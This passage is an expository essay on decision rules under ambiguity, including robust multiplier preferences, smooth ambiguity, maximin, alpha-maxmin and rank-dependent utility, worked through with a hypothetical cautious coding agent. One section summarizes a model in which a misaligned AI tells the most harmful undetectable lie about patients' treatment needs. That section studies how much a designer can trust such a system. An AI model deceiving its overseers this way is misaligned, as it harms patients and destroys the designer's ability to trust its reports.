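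When there are infinitely many possible results, the rule can fail if θ is too small. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* gives the example of a forecaster whose loss is half the squared error, which includes normally distributed noise. If θ is no larger than the variance of the noise, the adversary can make every forecast infinitely bad, so the rule cannot rank them. If θ is larger, the best robust forecast is the ordinary average, and the forecaster's doubts change only how good that forecast looks.

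### What the adversary's distribution is good for

A designer can inspect the tilted distribution, even though it is not the agent's belief. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1952 that people should inspect the worst prior and judge whether it is reasonable. A designer who sees that θ = 20 amounts to rejecting Bold as if H3 had a 32% chance may find that too cautious, or may decide it is what the company would want.

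The tilt depends on payoffs as well as evidence. In an example from the same chapter, a statistician must say which of two models produced some data. A correct answer is worth 1 if the first model is true and 0.5 if the second is. The starting credences are 0.51 and 0.49. As θ falls to zero, the adversary's prior moves to 0.22 and 0.78, because the statistician has less to gain when the second model is true.

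Hansen and Sargent also studied a version with a limit, in which the adversary may use any prior within a fixed relative entropy without a penalty. This is maximin over a set of priors again. The adversary's best prior against Bold at θ = 20 has a relative entropy of 0.18. If we make 0.18 the limit for every action, Bold scores −0.54 and Middle scores 3.84. The adversary barely distorts the credences against Middle when there is a penalty, but with the limit it distorts them as far as it can against both actions, so Middle looks worse although it is not very sensitive to the credences.

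A designer can also combine the two by applying no penalty to priors within a set and penalizing other priors by their distance from the set. Strzalecki proves that the score is then the lowest value the exponential formula gives for any prior in the set. If credences in H3 from 0.05 to 0.2 carry no penalty, and θ is 20 outside that range, Bold scores −1.25 and Middle 4.39.

### How much an unlikely hypothesis counts

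Maximin rejects Bold even if the credence in H3 is one in a million. With that credence, and H1 still twice as likely as H2, the multiplier rule with θ at 20 prefers Bold to Middle, scoring them 8.58 and 5.66.

The multiplier rule also does better than alpha-maxmin on unlikely good news. Adding a hypothesis with credence 0.001 under which Bold is worth 100 raised Bold's alpha-maxmin score by 18, with α at 0.8 and every prior allowed. It raises Bold's multiplier score by only 0.02, because the adversary minimizes the score and making good news more likely would increase it.

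Unlikely hypotheses can still dominate the multiplier score if their values are bad enough, because the exponential grows so quickly. Suppose Bold is worth −400 under a hypothesis with a credence of one in a million. This lowers its expected value by 0.0004, but with θ at 20 it brings the multiplier score down to about −124. Some philosophers already complain that unlikely theories with enormous stakes have too much influence on expected value, and such theories have far more influence on the multiplier score. A designer who uses this rule therefore has to limit how bad the values can get.

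### Units and zero points

Maccheroni and colleagues derived their family of preferences by weakening one of Gilboa and Schmeidler's conditions. The original condition requires that blending each of two actions with the same sure result never changes which one the chooser prefers. The weaker condition allows the preference to depend on how much of the sure result goes into the blend, but not on how good that result is.

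The coding agent's choices show the difference. With θ at 40, it prefers Middle (5.06) to Bold (4.64). If a fair coin decides whether the agent's choice takes effect or the company gets a fixed 2, the agent prefers Bold (3.64) to Middle (3.54), because the coin halves the stakes but leaves the adversary's penalty for changing the probabilities the same. The agent would still prefer Bold if the fixed result were 50.

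It makes sense for caution to grow with the stakes, but θ must then be in the same units as value. Strzalecki proves that, once we fix the scale of value, a person's choices among a rich enough set of options determine a finite θ exactly, and that multiplying all values by ten requires multiplying θ by ten to represent the same choices. If a designer rescales a reward model, the learned function that scores a system's outputs, without rescaling θ to match, the system becomes more or less cautious.

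The multiplier rule and maximin need the value hypotheses to share a zero point as well as a unit. Suppose we add 13 to the value of every action under H3 and change nothing else. Expected value ranks the actions as before, because the differences between actions under each hypothesis are the same. But with θ at 20, the multiplier rule now picks Bold instead of Middle, since H3 no longer looks as bad, and maximin picks Middle instead of Safe. Nobody has a good account of what makes a 0 under "the company wants speed" equal to a 0 under "the company wants nothing to change".

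### Why this cost function and not another

Relative entropy makes the mathematics easy, but that is a weak reason for a system to use it, and other measures of distance also work. If the penalty is instead θ times half the average squared deviation of p/q from one, the score for Bold at θ = 20 is exactly the mean minus the variance over 2θ. This gives 3.87, compared with 3.06 under relative entropy, and the adversary raises the probability of H3 to 0.23 instead of 0.32. *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification* points out that the conditions behind variational preferences do not determine which penalty to use.

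Maccheroni and colleagues doubted that any meaningful condition on choices would single out relative entropy, but Strzalecki found that existing conditions do. The main one, the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, requires that if two actions give the same result under some hypothesis, the ranking between them does not depend on what that result is. A second requires that your choice of which of two events to bet on does not depend on the size of the prize. A variational chooser who meets these conditions, and a technical one about splitting events into small pieces, must be using θ times relative entropy.

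Many people violate the sure-thing principle, despite its appeal. In Ellsberg's urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, most people prefer a bet on red to a bet on yellow, but switch to yellow when both bets also win on black. The multiplier rule cannot reproduce this switch if the adversary tilts the probabilities of the three colours directly. It does reproduce the preference for an urn with a known mixture over one with an unknown mixture, as long as the adversary can't change the known odds. Strzalecki suggests measuring θ by the difference in what someone would pay to bet on each urn. If you would pay $50 for a bet that wins $100 on the known urn but only $45 for the same bet on the unknown one, and you value money in proportion to its amount, your θ is about 250. θ can also be set by how easily data could distinguish the adversary's model from the agent's.

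### Smooth ambiguity

The switch from red to yellow makes sense if people think about what might be in the urn, instead of only which colour might come out. This is how Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, set up the problem. The chooser has a collection of priors and a probability for each one. She works out an action's expected value under each prior, applies an increasing function φ to each result, and averages the transformed results using her probabilities for the priors:

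score = average over priors of φ(expected value under the prior)

Smooth ambiguity preferences apply a function φ to an action's expected value under each prior and average the results, with no adversary choosing the prior. If φ is a straight line, the rule is expected value. If φ is concave, flattening as values rise, a loss under one prior counts for more than an equal gain under another, so the chooser avoids actions whose expected value varies across the priors.

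Suppose the urn with the unknown mixture is equally likely to be 25% or 75% black, and φ is the square root. A $100 bet on black then has an expected value of either $25 or $75. The average of the square roots is 6.83, which is the square root of 46.65, so the chooser values the bet at $46.65. The same bet on the known urn is worth $50. In the urn with three colours, red has a known chance of one third, and black or yellow together have a known chance of two thirds. A chooser with a concave φ therefore bets on red rather than black, and on black or yellow rather than red or yellow.

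Under maximin over priors, the score has a corner wherever the worst prior changes, and a small change in the options can make the chooser's trade-offs change abruptly. The smooth rule has no these corners, which makes it easier to calculate with. Klibanoff and colleagues show that maximin over a given set of priors is the limit of their smooth rule as aversion to ambiguity becomes infinite.

Multiplier and smooth ambiguity preferences can rank actions identically when φ is exponential. Suppose each prior puts all its probability on one value hypothesis, and each hypothesis gives an action a single value. With φ(x) = −exp(−x/θ), the smooth score is −E[exp(−value/θ)]. Changing the sign, taking the logarithm and multiplying by −θ undoes φ and converts the score back into units of value. The result is −θ ln E[exp(−value/θ)], which is the multiplier formula. So a chooser who imagines an adversary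 takes the same actions as one who dislikes variation across hypotheses. Someone who trusts the credences completely but dislikes risk may also take them.

φ can take other shapes, but the exponential has an advantage for value hypotheses. It is the only strictly concave shape, up to changes of scale, that keeps the ranking of options the same when we add a constant to every value under every hypothesis. With a square root, adding a positive constant could make the agent bolder, and the function is undefined for negative values.

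Klibanoff and colleagues' main claim is that their model separates ambiguity, which lies in the chooser's beliefs about the priors, from the chooser's attitude to it, which φ represents. The economist Larry Epstein challenged this in 2010 with thought experiments modelled on Ellsberg's. Klibanoff and colleagues derive φ from bets on which prior is correct, and they assume that people assign ordinary probabilities to those bets. Epstein objected that someone who dislikes betting on a ball from an urn of unknown contents may also dislike betting on the contents, for the same reason. If so, those bets can't isolate the attitude to ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues replied in 2012 that their model handles Epstein's cases without difficulty and that the separation survives.

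Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, later derived the smooth ambiguity model from choices among ordinary actions, without bets on the priors. In particular, they study the case where the chooser believes that enough data would reveal the true prior. That belief suits an urn, from which one can keep drawing balls, but it suits value hypotheses less well, because different hypotheses about what people want can fit all of their behaviour.

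Epstein's worry seems to me to matter for an AI system, whether or not it succeeds as a criticism of the economics. The system's probabilities for the hypotheses are the numbers a designer has least reason to trust, and the smooth rule uses them as they are. Two coding agents might both have credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, one relying on hundreds of similar projects and the other on a guess. The smooth rule gives both agents the same scores unless the designer gives the guessing agent a smaller θ. But then θ depends on the quality of the evidence, and no longer represents only an attitude to ambiguity.

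### Doubting the credences and doubting the hypotheses

An agent can doubt how much weight to give each model, and it can also doubt the probabilities within a model. Hansen and Sargent (2023), in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, a journal article that shares its title with the book chapter, call the first kind of doubt "ambiguity" and the second "misspecification". They argue that the conditions in Maccheroni and colleagues' and Strzalecki's work express ambiguity. Robust control was about misspecification, since engineers worried that their model of the machine was wrong.

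Suppose that, if H1 is true, rewriting the program has even odds of succeeding, which is worth 20, or failing, which is worth 0. The average is the 10 in the table of values. Set θ to 20 throughout. An agent that doubts only its credences uses that average, so Bold still scores 3.06. If the agent doubts only the even odds, the adversary shifts them toward failure, which lowers the value of rewriting under H1 from 10 to 7.60, and Bold scores 4.36. If the agent doubts both, Bold scores 2.01.

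Hansen and Sargent recommend a separate penalty for each kind of doubt, because people may trust one part of their model much more than the other. *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018) combines the two kinds of doubt in settings where decisions are made over time. Separate penalties are easy to justify for the coding agent, because the company's engineers may have good records of how often rewrites fail but none of what their managers will turn out to have wanted.

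Neither adversary can change the values that the hypotheses assign. If H1 is true but the company would rate a successful rewrite at 5 instead of 20, changing the probabilities won't correct the mistake. The agent will allow for it only if someone adds a hypothesis with the lower value.

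## Is a pessimism parameter a prior or a risk attitude under another name?

Defenders of expected value reply to all of these rules that if a cautious agent makes the same choices as some agent that maximizes expected value, its caution amounts to a belief or a value, and the designer should argue about it as one. An expected-value agent that takes Middle instead of Bold must either give H3 a probability above about 13% or value a rewrite that breaks what customers rely on at less than −27, rather than the −20 in the table. The company can look for evidence about the probability and has opinions about the value, but it is hard to say what evidence would bear on ε.

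The reply works only if such an expected-value agent exists, and that depends on the rule.

### The prior behind maximin

The statistician Abraham Wald, who brought maximin into statistics in the 1940s, treated a choice under uncertainty as a game against an opponent. The opponent picks the probabilities of the hypotheses to minimize the highest expected value the chooser can reach. A distribution that achieves this minimum is called a least favourable prior.

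In the coding agent example, if H1 stays twice as likely as H2 while the credence in H3 rises, the best expected value falls from 5.8 when H3 has 10% to about 4.9 at 13% and 2 at 65%. It can't fall below 2 because Safe is always worth 2, so every credence in H3 from about 65% upwards is least favourable. An expected-value agent with such a credence can do no better than Safe, the maximin choice.

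The mixture of expected value and minimum is even easier to translate into a prior. Bold and Middle both do worst under H3, and Safe does equally well everywhere, so putting a weight of ε on the minimum has the same effect as moving a share ε of all the credence to H3. The credence in H3 becomes 0.1 + 0.9ε. The switch from Bold to Middle at ε = 0.034 is the same one that occurs at a 13% credence in H3, and the switch to Safe at ε = 0.61 is the one that occurs at 65%. A designer who sets ε at 0.2 has built an agent that acts as if H3 had a probability of 28%, and others at the company could reasonably ask the designer to justify that probability.

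Maximin looks less reasonable than a fixed ε when both are translated into credences. Suppose Safe were worth 0.1 instead of 2. Maximin would still choose it, since Middle's minimum is 0, but an expected-value agent would need to give H3 at least 98% credence to do the same. As the value of Safe approaches zero, the credence needed to justify choosing it approaches certainty, whereas a fixed ε corresponds to the same credence in all of these cases.

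The translation of ε relies on Bold and Middle having the same worst hypothesis. If we bring back H4, the hypothesis under which leaving old code in place is a serious failing, Safe is worth −5 under it and the other two actions are worth 1. Bold and Middle still do worst under H3, but Safe now does worst under H4. The weight on the minimum therefore moves credence to H3 when the agent scores Middle and to H4 when it scores Safe, and no single set of credences can represent both shifts.

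Two offers show the conflict. A maximin agent choosing between Safe and a fixed −4 takes the −4, because Safe might be worth −5. An expected-value agent would do the same only if its credence in H4 were above 86%. A maximin agent choosing between Middle and a fixed 0.5 takes the 0.5. An expected-value agent would do that only if its credence in H4 were below 50%.

Within a single choice, randomizing restores the match. An agent that takes Middle with probability 7/8 and Safe with probability 1/8 averages 0.25 under both H3 and H4, and more under the other hypotheses, whereas Middle alone guarantees only 0. The least favourable prior puts probability 3/4 on H3 and 1/4 on H4. Under that prior, Middle and Safe are both worth 0.25, so the same lottery also maximizes expected value. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees such a match whenever there are finitely many actions and hypotheses.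 Without randomizing, a compromise action can have the highest minimum payoff even though no prior makes it the best option.

Randomizing does not help with the two offers above, because each needs its own prior. It is also a doubtful hedge for a company, which gets the result of one draw rather than the average.

### The risk attitude behind the multiplier rule

Because of its exponential formula, the multiplier rule can produce the same choices as an expected-value agent that fully trusts its credences but dislikes risk. Strzalecki points out that no set of choices can distinguish the two if every option's results depend only on events without known odds.

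An observer needs a second source of uncertainty to tell them apart. Suppose an action yields 20 or 0 on the toss of a fair coin, whichever hypothesis is true. An agent that doubts only its credences has no reason to doubt the coin, so it values the action at 10. The risk-averse agent also applies the exponential to the coin and values the action at 7.60 when θ is 20. If the alternative is a fixed 9, the first agent chooses the coin toss and the second chooses the 9.

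Strzalecki's method relies on the same contrast. It measures θ from the prices of bets on two urns, using the price of the bet on the known mixture to account for ordinary risk aversion. He also shows that the odds of the second source do not have to be objective, as long as the chooser may feel differently about the two sources. Engineers, for example, might feel differently about uncertainty over how often rewrites fail and uncertainty over what their managers want.

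Strzalecki proves that, among variational rules, only the one with a relative entropy penalty is equivalent to averaging transformed values in this way. So neither maximin over several priors nor a rule that penalizes squared deviation from the credences can be restated as risk aversion.

Economists have had this argument about real data. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* describes how, in 2000, Thomas Tallarini fitted American asset prices with a model of a representative consumer. The fit required a risk-aversion coefficient of about 50 under one model of consumption growth and about 75 under another. Robert Lucas objected that nobody has found coefficients of 50 or 100 in people's portfolios, their insurance deductibles, the extra pay for jobs with uncertain earnings, or state lottery revenues.

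Barillas, Hansen and Sargent replied in 2009 that the same numbers describe a consumer with ordinary risk aversion who doubts the model of growth. With a discount factor of 0.995, a risk-aversion coefficient of 50 converts to a θ of about 4.1, and the two consumers rank all the consumption plans in the model identically. But the consumer who dislikes well-understood fluctuations would benefit from steadier growth, while the one who doubts the model would benefit from better grounds for trusting it.

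A designer has to decide in advance whether θ expresses doubt about the credences or the company's dislike of bad surprises, because watching the agent choose among rewrites will not show which. Suppose records from hundreds of similar projects confirm that the right credences are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If θ expresses doubt, the designer should now raise it, which makes the agent bolder. If θ expresses dislike of bad surprises, the records are no reason to change it.

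QuantEcon also considers an agent that believes the adversary's distribution. This agent agrees with the multiplier agent about asset prices, but only for the consumption process that produced that distribution. They can disagree elsewhere, as the coding agent example shows. With θ at 20, the adversary's response to Middle raises the credence in H3 to 12.9%. An expected-value agent with those credences would value Bold at 4.94 and Middle at 4.93, so it would choose Bold, although the multiplier rule scores Bold at 3.06 and Middle at 5.02. The rules disagree because the adversary would respond to Bold with a much more pessimistic distribution, while the expected-value agent uses the same beliefs for every action.

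### When α is the probability of an enemy

Alpha-maxmin looks like the hardest rule to reduce to expected value, because nobody thinks the best and worst priors are the only two possibilities. But *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) describes a situation in which α can be an ordinary probability.

A designer uses an AI to help decide which patients to treat. Treating a patient who needs it is worth 1, treating one who doesn't is worth −1, and leaving a patient alone is worth 0. The designer knows what share of patients need treatment and chooses which of their attributes the AI can see. The AI reports how those attributes relate to need, and the designer treats any group in which at least half the patients need treatment according to the report. An aligned AI reports the truth, while a misaligned one tells the most harmful lie that fits what the designer already knows.

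Suppose 40% of patients need treatment and the designer reveals an attribute that splits patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, the AI reports this, and the designer gets 0.4. But a misaligned AI could report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do. That also averages to 40% across all patients, so the designer can't detect the lie, treats the whole larger group and gets −0.6.

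Fudenberg and Liang score each choice of attributes as α times the worst case plus 1 − α times the best case. On one interpretation, the designer is maximizing expected value and α is the probability that the AI is misaligned. If 40% of patients need treatment, the attribute above scores 0.4 − α. The designer could instead reveal an attribute that isolates slightly less than 20% of patients. The AI can't persuade the designer to treat everyone else, because at least half of them would have to need treatment, which is more than the 40% known to need it. The best and worst cases are then close to 0.2 and −0.2. The first attribute is best when α is below 1/3, the second when α is between 1/3 and 1/2, and revealing nothing when α is above 1/2. If less than a third of patients need treatment, the designer goes directly from full trust to none at 1/2.

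That threshold of one half depends on strong assumptions. The best case combines an honest AI with attributes that are as useful as possible, and the worst case combines a lying AI with attributes that make the lie as damaging as possible. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Liang give nature its own probability of being unfavourable. Their result implies that, when less than a third of patients need treatment, revealing attributes is worthwhile as long as this probability and the probability that the AI is misaligned add up to less than 1. If nature is unfavourable with a probability of 10%, the designer should use the AI until the chance that it is misaligned reaches 90%. When nature is favourable, the most harm a hostile AI can do is to report that the attribute is useless, and then the designer treats nobody and loses nothing.

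The threshold also moves if the designer can choose how informative an attribute could be. If 30% of patients need treatment, the designer then trusts the AI fully up to an α of 0.35 and partly up to about 0.71. Between those two values, the designer picks attributes that can prove a patient needs treatment but can never show that a patient almost certainly doesn't. At an α of 0.5, no patient's chance of needing treatment can fall below about 16%, so the treatment still helps some victims of a lie.

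In this model, α is a probability because the adversary, a misaligned AI, sees which attributes it has before it lies. Value hypotheses do not react in this way. With α at 0.6 and the coding agent's narrow set of priors, Bold and Middle score as if H3 had a probability of 14%, but an action that did best under H3 would score as if H3 had a probability of 11%. The agent's credence in H3 can't be both.

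### Is it rational to dislike ambiguity?

A cautious decision rule may be a mistake even if no expected-value agent would make the same choices. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1975 that following maximin is a mistake, in a critique of the philosopher John Rawls, who had used the rule to defend his principles of justice. Harsanyi imagined someone with a tedious, badly paid job in New York who is offered a much better one in Chicago but would have to fly there. Under maximin, they should stay in New York because the plane might crash, and by the same reasoning they should never cross a street.

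The example is decisive against using maximin when there are good statistics, as there are for flights. It has less force against a system that has no record of how often its hypotheses about people's wishes turn out to be true. It has even less against a rule that puts a modest weight on the worst case, because that rule would accept the job. Harsanyi also pointed out that a person who follows maximin behaves as if the worst possibility were certain or nearly so. The credence in H3 likewise rose to or near certainty as Safe became less valuable.

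Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, criticize the whole family of rules. They dispute the claim that the Ellsberg choices are rational, using a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler, two founders of the field. By this test, a choice is rational if the chooser does not regret it after someone explains its implications without adding new information.

One implication is that sticking to a plan can mean letting money already spent affect a later choice. The 2008 draft of *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* illustrates this with Ellsberg's three-colour urn, which holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow. A bettor with the usual preferences chooses black over red, but red or yellow over black or yellow. Suppose she can first pay a fee that adds a prize if the ball is yellow. She then learns whether it is yellow, and if it isn't, she bets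 on black or red. By then the fee is spent and she can no longer win the yellow prize. Yet to follow the plan she preferred at the start, she has to bet on red if she paid the fee and on black if she didn't. If she bets on black in both cases, she abandons that plan, which economists call dynamic inconsistency.

A bettor who foresees this may not want the information. Suppose the prizes are $10 and she applies maximin over every mixture the urn could contain. If she hears nothing about the ball, she can bet on red or yellow, which is worth $6.67 to her. If she will hear whether it is yellow, she expects to end up betting on black, which makes the whole bet worth $3.33. She would therefore pay up to $3.33 not to be told. This matters to designers because a coding agent built to be cautious would defeat its purpose if it avoided asking the company what it wants.

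Al-Najjar and Weinstein think the urn choices come from applying a sensible habit where it doesn't belong. In everyday life, the person offering a bet may have manipulated the odds, so it makes sense to be wary. People carry this wariness over to experiments in which nobody can manipulate anything. On this account, caution is reasonable towards an AI that may be lying, as in *Friend or Foe*, but a mistake when nobody could have manipulated the odds. Nobody is working against the coding agent, but searching hard for high scores puts it in a position close to that of the driver in the minefield.

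The main defence of ambiguity aversion concerns where priors come from. In *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009) argue that without information any choice of prior is arbitrary, and that admitting this is more rational than pretending to have a prior. They see rationality as a compromise between making consistent choices and making choices one can justify, similar to the compromises people make in moral dilemmas. In *Rationality of belief* (2012), they add that the Bayesian approach cannot describe how anyone forms a prior.

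They also argue that Savage's axioms, including the sure-thing principle, are more compelling when the possible states are given naturally than when a theorist has constructed them. The colours in an urn are given, whereas H1, H2 and H3 are one person's attempt to list what a company might want, and another person would have listed something else. An agent choosing between rewriting the program and fixing bugs therefore has one of the best excuses for violating the axioms.

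Al-Najjar and Weinstein concede part of this in their *Rejoinder* (2009), where they accept that the Bayesian method does not explain what makes a belief reasonable. Nehring, in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (2009), agrees with them that the existing literature has not shown Ellsberg's choices to be rational responses to ambiguity. But he thinks a rational chooser aims for robustness instead of avoiding ambiguity, and that a robust choice properly depends on the context, so it can violate the usual consistency requirements. If he is right, the two offers that no single prior could explain are not evidence of a mistake.

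We can also judge a cautious choice by whether it can be defended in argument. *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes decisions that a person can convince others are right from decisions that others can't convince her are wrong. Frick and colleagues' uncontroversial comparisons are the first kind. With the narrow set of priors, the coding agent can convince the company that Middle is better than Safe. It can't do the same for Middle over Bold, but nobody can convince the agent that Bold is better.

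None of these defences supports a particular number. Someone who finds it arbitrary to give H3 exactly 10% can justify using a range of priors, but they still have to choose α, ε and θ, and a critic can call an α of 0.6 just as arbitrary.

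## Can objectives be weighted by how badly an action does on them?

The rules so far each use a single number to set how cautious the agent is. Another family uses several weights, one for each rank from an action's worst value to its best. The simplest rule in this family is ordered weighted averaging, which Ronald Yager introduced in 1988. The agent multiplies each of an action's values by the weight for its rank and adds up the results. The weights sum to one and are the same for every action.

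Suppose the weights are 0.5 on the worst value, 0.3 on the second worst and 0.2 on the best. Bold scores 0.5 × (−20) + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = −6.2. Middle scores 0 + 1.5 + 1.2 = 2.7 and Safe scores 2, so the coding agent chooses Middle.

Putting all the weight on the worst value gives maximin. Equal weights give the plain average, which is −1.33 for Bold and 3.67 for Middle. Hurwicz's rule puts α on the worst value, 1 − α on the best and nothing in between, so it gives Bold the same score whether Bold is worth 6 or −20 under H2. Giving the middle values some weight fixes this. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on the worst, middle and best values, Bold's score falls from −6.2 to −14 when its value under H2 drops from 6 to −20.

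Like Hurwicz's rule, ordered weighted averaging ignores the credences, so no set of weights gives expected value. The score also depends on how finely the designer divides the hypotheses. If the designer writes H3 as four hypotheses, one for each thing customers rely on, the plain average for Middle drops to 11/6 (about 1.83) and the agent switches to Safe. Hurwicz's condition about merging hypotheses rules out this dependence.

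When the weights decrease from the worst result to the best, the score is also a maximin score, because it equals the lowest total over every way of assigning the weights to the objectives, a fact used in *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026). The coding agent therefore acts as if its set of priors contained the six distributions that give the three hypotheses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in some order. The set excludes the agent's own credences of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which are more lopsided than any mixture of those six.

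### Transforming the credences

Weights for particular hypotheses can't simply be added to weights for ranks. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that giving particular individuals more importance violates permutation invariance, Hurwicz's shuffling condition applied to people. This condition is more appropriate for people than for hypotheses with unequal credences.

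The economist John Quiggin found a way to use both ranks and probabilities in 1982, in what economists now call rank-dependent utility. The chooser starts from the worst value and adds each improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well:

score = worst + r(probability of at least the middle value) × (middle − worst) + r(probability of the best) × (best − middle)

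If r(p) = p, this rule is the same as expected value. Suppose instead that r(p) = p². Bold has a 0.9 chance of being worth at least 6 and a 0.6 chance of being worth 10, so it scores −20 + 0.81 × 26 + 0.36 × 4 = 2.5. Middle scores 0.81 × 5 + 0.36 × 1 = 4.41, and Safe scores 2. The rule adds up credences before applying r, so dividing H3 into four no longer changes the scores.

With the squared transform, an action's score is its average value under the worse of two hypotheses drawn independently at random according to the credences. For Bold, this is 2.5. For any whole number k, the transform pᵏ uses the worst of k draws. Bold wins when k is below about 1.25, Middle when k is between about 1.25 and 8.75, and Safe when k is higher.

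The squared transform gives H3 a weight of 0.19 instead of 0.1 in Bold's score. It can at most double the weight of an unlikely hypothesis, so it avoids the multiplier rule's worst fault. A hypothesis with a credence of one in a million, under which Bold is worth −400, brought Bold's multiplier score down to about −124, but it lowers the squared score by only about 0.0008.

In 1987 the economist Menahem Yaari proposed a "dual" of expected utility, the usual theory of risk aversion. Expected utility represents risk aversion by transforming the values, but Yaari's rule leaves them unchanged and transforms the probabilities instead. Laeven and Stadje report that Yaari thought his rule especially suitable for a firm that maximizes profit. Multiplying every value by ten also multiplies every score by ten without changing r, which is a practical advantage over θ.

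### Averaging the worst cases

Banks measure risk with a special case of this rule, called expected shortfall or conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages outcomes over the worst q share of the probability. With q at 0.2, the worst fifth of the agent's credence consists of the 0.1 on H3 and 0.1 of the 0.3 on H2. Bold therefore scores the average of −20 and 6, which is −7, and Middle scores 2.5, so the agent chooses Middle. With q at 0.1, only H3 counts and the agent chooses Safe.

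| Rule | Bold | Middle | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | −6.2 | 2.7 | 2 |
| Squared transform | 2.5 | 4.41 | 2 |
| Worst 20% of credence | −7 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Worst 10% of credence | −20 | 0 | 2 |

CVaR is easy to explain to a company, but it ignores everything outside the tail. With q at 0.2, Middle would score 2.5 even if it were worth 600 under H1. In Quiggin's formula, the r for CVaR is zero up to 1 − q and then rises linearly to one. An r that always rises would give the 600 some weight.

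If r is convex (it gets steeper as p rises), the rule is again maximin over a set of priors. For CVaR, the set contains every prior that gives no hypothesis more than 1/q times its credence. For the squared transform, it contains every prior that gives each group of hypotheses at least the square of the group's credence, so H3 can have at most 0.19. A function r can therefore generate a set of priors from a single list of credences, so the designer doesn't have to draw the set's boundary by hand.

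### Which condition the rules give up

Rank-dependent rules differ from expected value because they restrict Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that if two actions have the same result under a hypothesis, that result should not affect the choice between them. Rank-dependent rules follow the principle only when the actions involved rank the hypotheses in the same order.

In the coding agent's case, suppose the company buys insurance that adds 26 to the value of every action if H3 is true. Each action's expected value rises by 2.6, so their ranking by expected value stays the same. Under the squared transform, Bold is now worth 10, 6 and 6 under H1, H2 and H3 and scores 7.44, while Middle is worth 6, 5 and 26 and scores 5.69. The agent switches to Bold because the insurance pays out only under H3, where Bold does badly. A bonus that was largest under H1 and smallest under H3 would have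 raised both scores by the same amount.

A review of Lara Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* presents the best-known case against the sure-thing principle, from the economist Maurice Allais. It involves three events, with probabilities of 89%, 10% and 1%, and three prizes, assumed here to be worth 0, 5 and 10.

| Bet | 89% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| L2 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
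| L3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| L4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Many people prefer L1 to L2 but L4 to L3. The bets in each pair differ only in the last two columns, and those columns are the same in both pairs, so no one who maximizes expected value can have both preferences. The squared transform produces both, scoring L1 at 5 and L2 at 4.95, but L3 at 0.06 and L4 at 0.1.

Buchak, a philosopher, argues that such preferences are rational and that the function r represents a person's attitude to risk, separate from what they value and what they believe. She calls the rule risk-weighted expected utility. According to Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, she also considers it rational to maximize expected utility, but does not think rationality requires it.

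### Paying to stay ignorant

The main objection to Buchak's theory is that it can lead people to follow one plan when another would have been better whatever happened. Her reply to Briggs and Pettigrew discusses a version in which the chooser can receive a small bonus and information before choosing between L1 and L2.

Suppose the bonus is worth 0.01, and the information is whether the 89% event has occurred. If the event has not occurred, L2 offers a 10 in 11 chance of 10, which scores 8.26 under the squared transform, so the chooser will take L2 over the sure 5. If it has, both bets pay 5 and she may as well take L2. She foresees that accepting the information amounts to choosing L2 plus the bonus, which scores 4.96, so she turns it down and takes L1, which scores 5. But she could have accepted the information and still taken L1, for 5.01 in every case.

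Buchak, in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, agrees that it is irrational to choose a plan when a better one is available in every case, but she argues that the better plan may not be available. If a person controls only what she does at each moment, she can't choose now to take L1 later, any more than she could choose for someone else. If she can settle on a plan and keep to it, the better plan is available and she will choose it. Buchak admits a drawback of her theory, which is that nobody can combine it with both the view that a person controls only her present action and the view that rationality applies to her choices over time.

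A designer can program an agent to keep to a plan. After learning that the 89% event had not occurred, such an agent would take a sure 5 over a bet that it now scores at 8.26, which would be hard to explain to the company. An agent that doesn't keep to a plan is worse, because it gives something up to avoid information, as the maximin bettor does with Ellsberg's three-colour urn.

Pettigrew suggested that Buchak's choosers maximize expected value over more finely described results, so that 10 from Bold counts as a different result from 10 from another action. In the squared score, H1 has a weight of 0.36 and a credence of 0.6, so Bold's 10 is multiplied by 0.36/0.6 and becomes 6. The same adjustment turns its 6 under H2 into 9 and its −20 into −38, and the expected value of these new numbers is again 2.5. Buchak objects that the new numbers don't represent anything about the chooser. In this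 example, Bold's new number is higher under H2 than under H1. Subtracting 6 from every value in the original table changes no choice, but the new numbers become 2.4 under H1 and 0 under H2, which reverses the order.

### Rank weights in AI training

Researchers who train systems to serve several people or goals at once use ordered weighted averaging with weights that decrease from the worst-off to the best-off, and call it generalized Gini welfare. The justification for the weights is different there, because the groups of users all exist and all receive something, while at most one of the coding agent's hypotheses is true.

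Siddique, Li and Cao trained systems in three simulated settings, each with five random seeds: managing sea otters and the abalone they eat, gathering resources on a grid, and advertising seven products. Their methods had the highest Gini scores in all three. They also show that the best action can depend on what has happened already. Suppose the goal with the lower amount gets a weight of 0.8 and the other gets 0.2, and that the first goal has received 10 so far and the second nothing. An action that adds 10 to the second goal scores 2 by itself, and one that adds 5 to each scores 5. Counting the past, the totals are (10, 10) and (15, 5), which score 10 and 7, so adding 10 to the second goal is better.

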